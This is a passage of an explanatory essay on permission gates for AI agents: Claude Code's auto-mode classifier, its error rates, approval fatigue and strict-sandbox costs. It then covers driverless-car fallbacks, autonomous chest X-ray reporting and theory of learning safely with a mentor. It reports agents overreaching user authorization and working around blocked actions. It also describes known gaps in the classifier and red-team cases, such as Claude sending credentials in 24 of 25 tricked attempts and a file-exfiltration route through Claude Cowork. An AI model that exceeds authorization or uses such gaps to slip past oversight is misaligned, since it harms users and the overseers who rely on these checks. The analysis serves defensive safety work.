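1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, are on a fixed allowlist and run at once. Commands that match the user's own rules also run, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any program.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without further checks, because the user can review those edits in version control, the software that records changes to code.
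3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block, it evaluates the action again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

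The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hidden instructions. As a result, it can't always determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

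When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A false refusal therefore usually leads to one retry rather than ending the task.

### Part denylist, part allowlist

In March, the classifier's instructions contained more than 20 rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside the company. The classifier blocked very few ordinary actions, so in practice most actions that nobody had listed went ahead, as they would with a denylist.

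The instructions take the opposite approach to consent, treating whatever the agent decides to do on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A user who writes "clean up my branches" hasn't authorized the agent to delete a whole batch of them. Similarly, the classifier treats only the current project's code repository as a trusted destination unless someone adds others to the list.

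Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, found that auto mode's decisions depended heavily on the user's message. They had Claude Code propose actions that its task didn't need, to test which ones auto mode would allow. Auto mode blocked some of these actions when the instruction to propose them was in the system prompt, the text that sets up the agent, but it allowed every action they presented when the same instruction was in the user's message.

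Rules also differ in how they treat missing information. In Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier blocks certain forced deletions if it can't tell what the command would delete, but it doesn't block an upload just because it can't tell whether a repository is public. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action, whereas the optional check that Weng and colleagues examined in Gemini CLI would have allowed it.

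### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on real actions by its employees' agents and on invented attempts to send data outside. The "overreaching" actions in the table are real cases in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked, of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
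| Overreaching actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, which is too few for a precise estimate. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval is 9.4% to 29.7% (p = 9/52, n = 52, z = 1.96). The same formula gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% for the rate of false refusals.

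Both ranges allow only for chance. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. The set therefore excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might miss a larger share of those.

The second stage makes the system much less annoying and somewhat less safe. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The second stage then avoids about 810 false refusals and lets through about one more dangerous action. On those numbers, it does more good than harm only if a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false refusal. A retry takes little effort, so the first stage alone might be better for an agent that can reach a company's live database. But frequent blocks would bring back the prompts that auto mode replaced.

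In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Most of these errors therefore came from the part of the design that works like an allowlist. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. A version that received only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

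Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action.

### Approval fatigue

Few people seem to have reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic noticed within weeks of Claude Code's launch that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, a problem it calls approval fatigue. It reported in March that users approved about 93% of prompts, and in August that they approved 97%.

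Most of the actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a particular action. A plan offers more to disagree with, so fatigue may explain only part of the difference.

Users also wrote rules to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Even if they cover only those with a rule, almost a quarter of active users had a permitted list that allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with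 permission checks switched off.

The software still checked commands against these lists exactly, but the entries had become too broad for the check to offer much protection, because broader entries spared users more prompts. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, but they apply again when it is off.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They may have been supervising it by interrupting when needed rather than reviewing each action, which requires enough skill and attention to notice when the agent goes wrong.

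### A test with 1,053 people

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

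The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped a command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People might read actions more closely if they saw only the few that a classifier flagged as uncertain, but the study didn't test that arrangement.

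Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, so by that point the testers may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from routine ones. The classifier's refusal rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the setting may have widened it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while the classifier's misses in March mostly involved unclear consent. Because the study counted only dangerous commands, it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have refused.

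### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference held at every severity level the company tested.

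These sessions involved actual work with real consequences, but users chose their own mode. They may have used manual approval for riskier tasks, which would make it look worse. The rate of serious harm among flagged sessions can also differ from the rate among all sessions. For example, if the safety system flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automatic ones, making auto mode slightly worse.

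Attack tests produced mixed evidence about how much the classifier contributes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

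In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test provides little evidence about how well the classifier works.

### Harder cases

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope or the risk unclear. They found that it missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute this result to a workload very different from the one that produced Anthropic's 17%.

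A learned judgment can also be more precise than a permitted list. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a monthly rent payment, which should rise to 1,200. Auto mode allowed that change and denied changes to 0 and to 0.01. Progent, which writes a permitted list for each task, allowed all three amounts. CaMeL, a defense that tracks where each value came from, denied even the correct one. One task out of 97 isn't enough to rank the systems, but it shows that an exact check can permit the wrong payment if the list doesn't specify the amount.

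A classifier that relies on users' intent has little basis for blocking an action they requested themselves. In an exercise in February 2026, before auto mode existed, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included sending secret credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access, applied regardless of what the user appeared to want, would have prevented this. Auto mode has since gained a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request.

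### Refusing everything unlisted

None of Anthropic's comparisons tests the design behind the original security argument, in which the system refuses anything not on the list. In Claude Code's manual mode, an unlisted command goes to a person, who nearly always approves it. The study therefore shows that tired people are a poor fallback, but not that allowing unlisted commands by default is safer than refusing them by default.

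Claude Code also offers the stricter design in a mode called "dontAsk", which automatically denies any action that would otherwise need approval. It runs only read-only actions and those that a rule or a user's own script has approved. Anthropic recommends this mode for automated jobs and restricted environments where someone can define in advance what the agent may do. In the 1,053-person study, such a mode would have blocked every dangerous command that its rules didn't permit, but a rule allowing any Python program might have let many through.

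The drawback is that a useful list takes work to maintain. Garner Health, a company with 550 employees, had been compiling lists of approved commands by hand, which its platform engineering manager called tedious in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Claude Code often rejected commands that combined several steps. The article is promotional, but the users it features also describe keeping some stricter limits. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, prohibit the most dangerous commands outright. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live systems. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

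### What strict limits cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of what agents lose under strict rules. The team ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and repeated each task three times under each of three policies. The open policy let agents do anything within an isolated test environment. The middle policy removed administrator rights. The strict policy also made most of the file system read-only and limited network access to 205 approved domains.

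The operating system enforced these limits by making forbidden actions fail, and nobody told the agents about them. The researchers adapted the list of domains from the default list for Claude Code on the web. They didn't add sites that particular tasks needed, so agents sometimes needed sites that the list's writers hadn't considered.

Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, and its cost rose by 21.4%.

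Some of this loss was unavoidable. Seven tasks required something that the strict policy prohibited, but the researchers confirmed that the other 82 were still solvable. On those, the average results were:

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
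| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost on these tasks. The approved domains, read-only files and other restrictions together account for the other 1.8. A short list of permitted destinations can lower the score less than one might expect, because agents often found what they needed at another permitted address. The network limit alone made only one of the 89 tasks impossible.

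The losses were also fairly predictable. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict policy, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, while on the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An organization could find many of the problem cases in advance by running known solutions under its own policy.

Agents rarely gave up when they were denied an action. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and traced nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a missing tool from its source code. An agent stopped at one boundary may therefore still do a lot elsewhere.

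Davidovich and colleagues measured only the drawbacks of strict limits, not how much harm the limits prevented. They also didn't compare strict limits with a classifier on the same tasks, so we can't tell from their results which is better overall.

The two approaches can work together. Before introducing auto mode, Anthropic added an optional sandbox to Claude Code that let the agent read files and edit its workspace but denied network access by default. This reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions within those limits. Enforced limits can also fail. In another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, the list of permitted destinations had to include Anthropic's own service, and an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use that service to receive a user's files. Anthropic fixed the problem by also checking whose account each request used.

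### Changes since the August launch

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, starting with a version that Aleinikov (2026) described on September 28 in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company's published safety data cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the classifier judges actions such as sending email or sharing documents.

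The list of blocked actions has also grown. The documentation now describes more than 40 kinds of action, compared with "more than twenty" rules in March, although the two counts may not be comparable. Recent additions include connecting to other machines that the agent didn't start. Each new entry closes a gap that someone found but, like the command denylists that Chen and Lin examined, the list may still have others.

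Anthropic has chosen the stricter default for scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present. Some of these runs could previously start in auto mode without anyone selecting it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) reports that in a later version, checked in mid-November, they started in manual mode unless the developer chose otherwise. Because nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has permitted it in advance or set up another way to approve it.

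## When is doing nothing the dangerous choice?

When Claude Code denies an action in an unattended script, the job may fail, but a developer can usually fix the problem and run it again. But a driverless car that stops because it can't interpret its surroundings may block an ambulance.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if stopping leaves it in a safe state, as with an elevator whose brakes close when the power goes out. A fail-operational system has to keep working after something goes wrong, at least for a while. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational because a plane can't stop in midair. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suits fail-safe systems, since a computer that refuses to open a file leaves the file unchanged.

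Whether stopping is safe can change during a task. A coding agent can safely decline to start moving customer records to a new database. But if it stops halfway, some records may be in the old database and some in the new one, which could be worse than never starting or finishing the move. A parked car can safely stay parked, but a car on a freeway has to keep driving until it can pull over safely.

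### Where a driverless car may drive

Each driverless car has a kind of allowlist called its operational design domain. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", such as certain types of road, times of day or weather. Its companion, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires a company to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside those conditions.

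If the car leaves its domain or an important part fails, a person takes over or the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The California rules define this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Both terms come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International.

The car also has to notice that conditions have changed, as guidance from the University of York points out. Software can check a location against a map exactly, but recognizing lanes closed for construction requires a learned model. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled 3,871 cars in 2026 because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars either failed to recognize the zone or gave too much priority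 to avoiding other hazards.

In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its operation there an "imminent hazard". The order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five US areas where it had offered the service (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

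Even when a car should stop, where it stops matters. The definition of a minimal risk condition covers only the risk of a crash, so a car stopped in an intersection might meet the definition while blocking a fire engine. California therefore asks companies to explain how a car with a failed driving system would move out of traffic where practicable, and how it would keep operating until it reached a place to stop. This is a fail-operational requirement, although the rules don't use the term.

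Sometimes a car has to move to be safe. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that got stuck at a rail crossing in November 2026. With the gates down and a train approaching, it got off the tracks by reversing through the barrier, which a rule against driving through barriers would have prevented.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Many traffic signals went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

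Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for an answer. This worked for the first few hours, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

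The company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes under a rule that counts cases where a car can't proceed without outside help. The total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, though some of those cars were already parked out of the way.

According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Firefighters at the substation had to spend time moving a third. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says its records undercount the problem, but that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from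 those of the power cut.

City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times while handling about 40% more 911 calls than average. One hotline call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The power cut had both increased the harm from a blocked street and made it harder to get a car moved.

### Why the requests piled up

A power cut affects many cars at once, so their requests for help tend to come at the same time. The local news outlet The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

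A backlog can form quickly. Suppose ten assistants can together answer 20 requests a minute from cars. If 18 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits 15 minutes for an assistant. Requests rose by only two thirds, but that was enough to exceed what the assistants could handle.

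Waiting cars can also create more work by getting in each other's way. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may need to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. A power cut slows human drivers too, but they can decide when to cross without calling anyone.

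Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. It has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

Marking the area makes the cars act more often without first sending a request to an assistant, which could let through more unsafe crossings. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often assistants used to tell cars not to cross. Neither of Waymo's accounts includes that figure. If assistants almost always approved the crossing, the requests caused delays and added little safety.

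In April, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules limiting how long emergency workers should have to wait. Since July, companies must certify that staff will answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, and that they will direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official request. During the power cut, the city sent such requests about the burning building at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. A dispatcher trying to get a Waymo moved from a nearby street was still on hold at 5:53.

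### When the fallback does the harm

The 2023 accident involving Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, had a different cause. On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes how the software decided whether to pull over or stay put after a collision, based on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. In a collision with a pedestrian, it wrongly classified the impact as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her along. She was dragged about 20 feet and critically injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged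 a pedestrian* (2023).

Pulling over is usually a sensible precaution and is close to what California now asks for after a system failure. But it is still an action, and the car had to recognize what had just happened to determine whether pulling over was safe. Cruise says the error could occur in the rare situation where a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. A system that falls back on a second action whenever it is unsure of the first must also be able to recognize whether the second is safe.

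Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles would have one to ten such collisions. Ordinary road tests could easily miss a fault that rare. Even after the accident, Cruise needed about three weeks to search past driving data and run simulations to assess how it might recur.

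The company recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that it says would have kept the car still on October 2. Forbidding any movement after a collision would be simpler, but then a minor scrape could leave a car standing in a freeway lane or on a rail crossing. Another option is to apply the allowlist principle to the fallback, so that the car moves only if its sensors confirm that nobody is in front of it or underneath it. The car would then stay still more often than necessary, and someone would have to move it.

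### X-rays that can wait for a radiologist

Abstaining works much better in chest X-ray screening. Most screening X-rays show nothing wrong, so software can report the ones it confidently finds normal and leave the rest to radiologists. The software is a recognizer whose only permitted action is to report an X-ray as normal.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of such systems. One of them, by Plesner and colleagues in Denmark, compared software's decisions with a reference diagnosis for 1,529 X-rays from hospital patients:

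| | Software reports as normal | Radiologist reads |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays | 120 | 309 |
| Abnormal X-rays | 10 | 1,090 |

The software would have handled 130 X-rays, or 8.5% of the total. (The review's figure of 28% is the share of normal X-rays.) It missed only 0.9% of the abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of those it reported as normal was abnormal.

This is mainly because 72% of the X-rays in the study were abnormal. If only 5% were, as might happen in a screening program, software with the same error rates would miss one abnormality for about every 590 X-rays it reported as normal. It would also handle about 27% of all X-rays instead of 8.5%. Software that recognizes normal cases is therefore safer and more useful where most cases are normal.

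Other studies found larger savings. The Dutch study *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, by Schalekamp and colleagues, reports that software could identify half of the normal X-rays while remaining very sensitive to urgent findings. That could reduce the work of reporting chest X-rays by 15%.

The largest test under real working conditions took place in Russia, where software sorted 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays as normal and missed 290 abnormal ones, or about one for every 1,090 it cleared. Vasilev, who led both this study and the review, says the software detected 99.9% of the abnormal X-rays. But the review's figures include no false alarms, which would mean that every X-ray left to radiologists, 45% of the total, was abnormal. The review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. If 10% of the X-rays were actually abnormal, the software missed about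 0.5% of those, rather than 0.1%.

### Why abstaining works here

When the software abstains, a radiologist reads the X-ray, as they would have without it. The image doesn't change in the meantime. Some patients need a quick answer, but abstaining leaves them in the queue they would have been in anyway, which is shorter because the software has removed some of the normal cases.

Refusals can also add only so much work to the department. If a new scanner made every image look unfamiliar, the software might abstain on all of them, and the radiologists would be back to their old workload. By contrast, Waymo's remote assistants had never driven the cars and couldn't have taken over the whole fleet. A hospital could lose this protection if it cut its radiology staff after the software reduced their work.

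The risk lies mostly in the X-rays that the software does report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that mistakes are usually caught by comparing reports by different readers, which isn't possible if no radiologist sees the image. They suggest having radiologists check a random sample. A normal X-ray also may not be enough to reassure a patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss might still need a CT scan, and software that looks only at the image would miss that.

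Removing the easy cases could also make radiologists' work harder. Nash and colleagues warn that a list of mostly difficult X-rays may be more tiring to read and may gradually change what radiologists consider normal. Mixing in some normal X-rays would help but lose some of the time saved.

British rules currently require a person to sign off every report, so hospitals there can't use the software this way. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a more cautious approach, piloted at a clinic in Singapore. If software labeled an X-ray normal, the patient's doctor could act on that result at once, and a radiologist's report followed by the next day. Doctors who were uncertain could ask for an earlier report. This gives up most of the savings in radiologists' time, but patients get results sooner and a missed abnormality may go uncorrected for only a day.

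### When inaction is a safe fallback

Doing nothing is a safe fallback only if the situation doesn't get worse while the system waits. The shop's customer can wait until Monday for a correction to a closed return, but a car in traffic can't wait indefinitely. During the July 4 holiday in 2026, Waymos idling in San Francisco's gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In such cases, the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule rises with every minute of delay, so a system that was right to wait at first may later need to act on the same evidence.

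Someone also has to be able to take over in time, with the skill, attention and information to decide well. A radiologist has the image and is trained to read it. A remote assistant needs a working connection to the car, and a disaster may interrupt that connection. Being present isn't enough either, as Claude Code's users showed when they approved nearly every prompt.

Refusals must also be few enough, and spread out enough, for that person to handle. The shop's assistant normally passes 100 of its 1,000 daily requests to staff, which takes them five hours. If a software update changes the format of order numbers and the recognizer rejects everything for a day, staff have 50 hours of work. The shop should plan for such days, which an average can hide. After the power cut, San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and joint exercises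 to test them.

Finally, nobody should be able to gain by making the system stop. Few people would benefit from having an X-ray sent to a radiologist unnecessarily. But anyone who wants to block a street could try to confuse driverless cars into stopping there, and a rival could flood the shop with strange requests until its staff had no time for real customers. A fraudster might also word a refund request oddly, hoping it will reach a tired employee who is easier to persuade than the software. To prevent that, the shop would also have to limit what its staff can approve.

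## Can an agent begin with nothing permitted and learn what is safe?

When the shop's assistant hands a case to staff, it could learn from their decision and handle similar cases itself. Its permitted list could then start empty and grow. A list that never changes goes out of date, but adding to it is also risky. Many of Claude Code's users, for example, wrote rules so broad that they permitted almost anything. Several groups of researchers have studied whether a system can learn what is safe without causing a disaster while it learns.

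### Learners that admit what they don't know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict form of learning called KWIK. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is correct. It receives inputs one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each input, it must either give an answer within a set margin of the truth or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then sees the right answer or a noisy version of it. A single answer outside the margin makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts.

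One of the paper's examples is a bar with an instigator and a peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. If the regulars are Ana, Bo and Cy, there are six possible pairings of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pairing that fits the evidence so far and predicts an outcome only if all the remaining pairings imply it.

| Night | Who is there | Pairings that predict a fight | Learner's answer | Outcome | Pairings left |
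|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Bo | 2 of 6 | Don't know | No fight | 4 |
| 2 | Ana | 1 of 4 | Don't know | No fight | 3 |
| 3 | Bo, Cy | 2 of 3 | Don't know | Fight | 2 |
| 4 | Ana, Cy | 0 of 2 | No fight | No fight | 2 |
| 5 | Cy | 1 of 2 | Don't know | Fight | 1 |

After four admissions that it doesn't know the answer, the learner has identified Cy as the person who starts fights and Ana as the one who prevents them, so it can answer correctly from then on. Each admission rules out at least one possible pairing of instigator and peacemaker, so six pairings allow at most five admissions. With 20 regulars, the limit is 379. A learner that memorized the outcome for each group of customers could need more than a million.

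Unlike the coverage guarantee for El-Yaniv and Wiener's similar method, the KWIK limit still holds if the inputs start coming from a new source.

For some kinds of rule, however, the limit is enormous. Suppose a shop grants a refund only if certain conditions all hold, and the learner must work out which of 40 yes-or-no conditions matter. According to Li, Littman and Walsh's figures, a learner that refuses whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them false refusals. A KWIK learner isn't allowed any mistakes, and it may have to admit that it doesn't know on the order of a million times. A shop would probably prefer the 41 false refusals, as long as someone corrects each one.

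Noise also raises the limit. The paper's method returns "I don't know" about 18,400 times before it can estimate how often a biased coin lands heads to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

The learner also needs a safe way to get the answers. In the bar example, it lets the customers in and sees whether they fight. KWIK grew out of research on exploration, in which a system deliberately tries what it doesn't know. In the paper's route-finding example, the agent provisionally assumes that an unfamiliar road carries no penalty, which encourages it to take that road. If an unfamiliar option could be disastrous, the learner needs a way to get the answer without trying it.

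### Judging a plan by its worst plausible outcome

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action on the agent's behalf. The agent considers a large set of world models, each predicting the observations and rewards that would follow from the agent's actions. It assigns each model a probability and updates the probabilities as it learns. To choose a plan, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models.

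Suppose the shop's assistant can correct a set of records one at a time or all at once, and it has three models of what might happen. The numbers are expected rewards, invented for this example.

| Plan | Model A (90% probable) | Model B (8%) | Model C (2%) | Worst case, β = 0.95 | Worst case, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All at once | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

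With β = 0.95, the assistant needs to consider only models A and B, and it makes the corrections all at once. With β = 0.99, it must also consider model C, so it makes them one at a time.

The agent defers to the mentor if even its best plan would earn zero in the worst case. It may also defer when it estimates that the mentor could earn much more than that plan would in the worst case.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it unless the mentor does so first. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or be able to recognize it when it happens, but some of the agent's models must be able to detect it.

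The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, this model fits the evidence exactly as well as the true model does, so the agent cannot rule it out. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model among those it considers, so any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero reward from then on.

The chance that the agent causes the event first is at most

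(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the disaster model. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999999, which means the agent can ignore only one part in 100 million of its belief. An initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help by raising the probability of the true model, and of the disaster model along with it.

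In the long run, the agent's expected reward at least approaches the mentor's, and the chance that it defers to the mentor approaches zero. The paper gives no timescale for either, and the method needs far too much computation to use in practice.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar guarantee from a simpler agent. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's forecast of its own reward falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its forecast is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to take over.

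A given L protects only against events that a sufficiently short computer program could detect. Each extra bit in that program doubles the L required and roughly doubles the paper's upper limit on how often a mentor has to step in for safety. Protection against disasters that are complicated to describe may therefore require much more help from the mentor.

To learn from its mentors, the agent also hands control to one of them at random times, for longer sessions that become less frequent. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. This can take a long time. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, mentors following the paper's schedule would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

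### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Most learning algorithms with proven performance try every option to see what works. That is reasonable if later successes can make up for early mistakes, so that only the average matters. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study mistakes that nobody can undo, where the agent has to keep its total risk low. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one.

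Trial and error can't achieve this because an untried action might turn out very well or very badly, and the agent can't tell which without trying it. Their agent asks a mentor instead. At each step it does roughly the following:

1. Predict what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
2. Among the stored situations in which the mentor chose that action, find the one most similar to the present.
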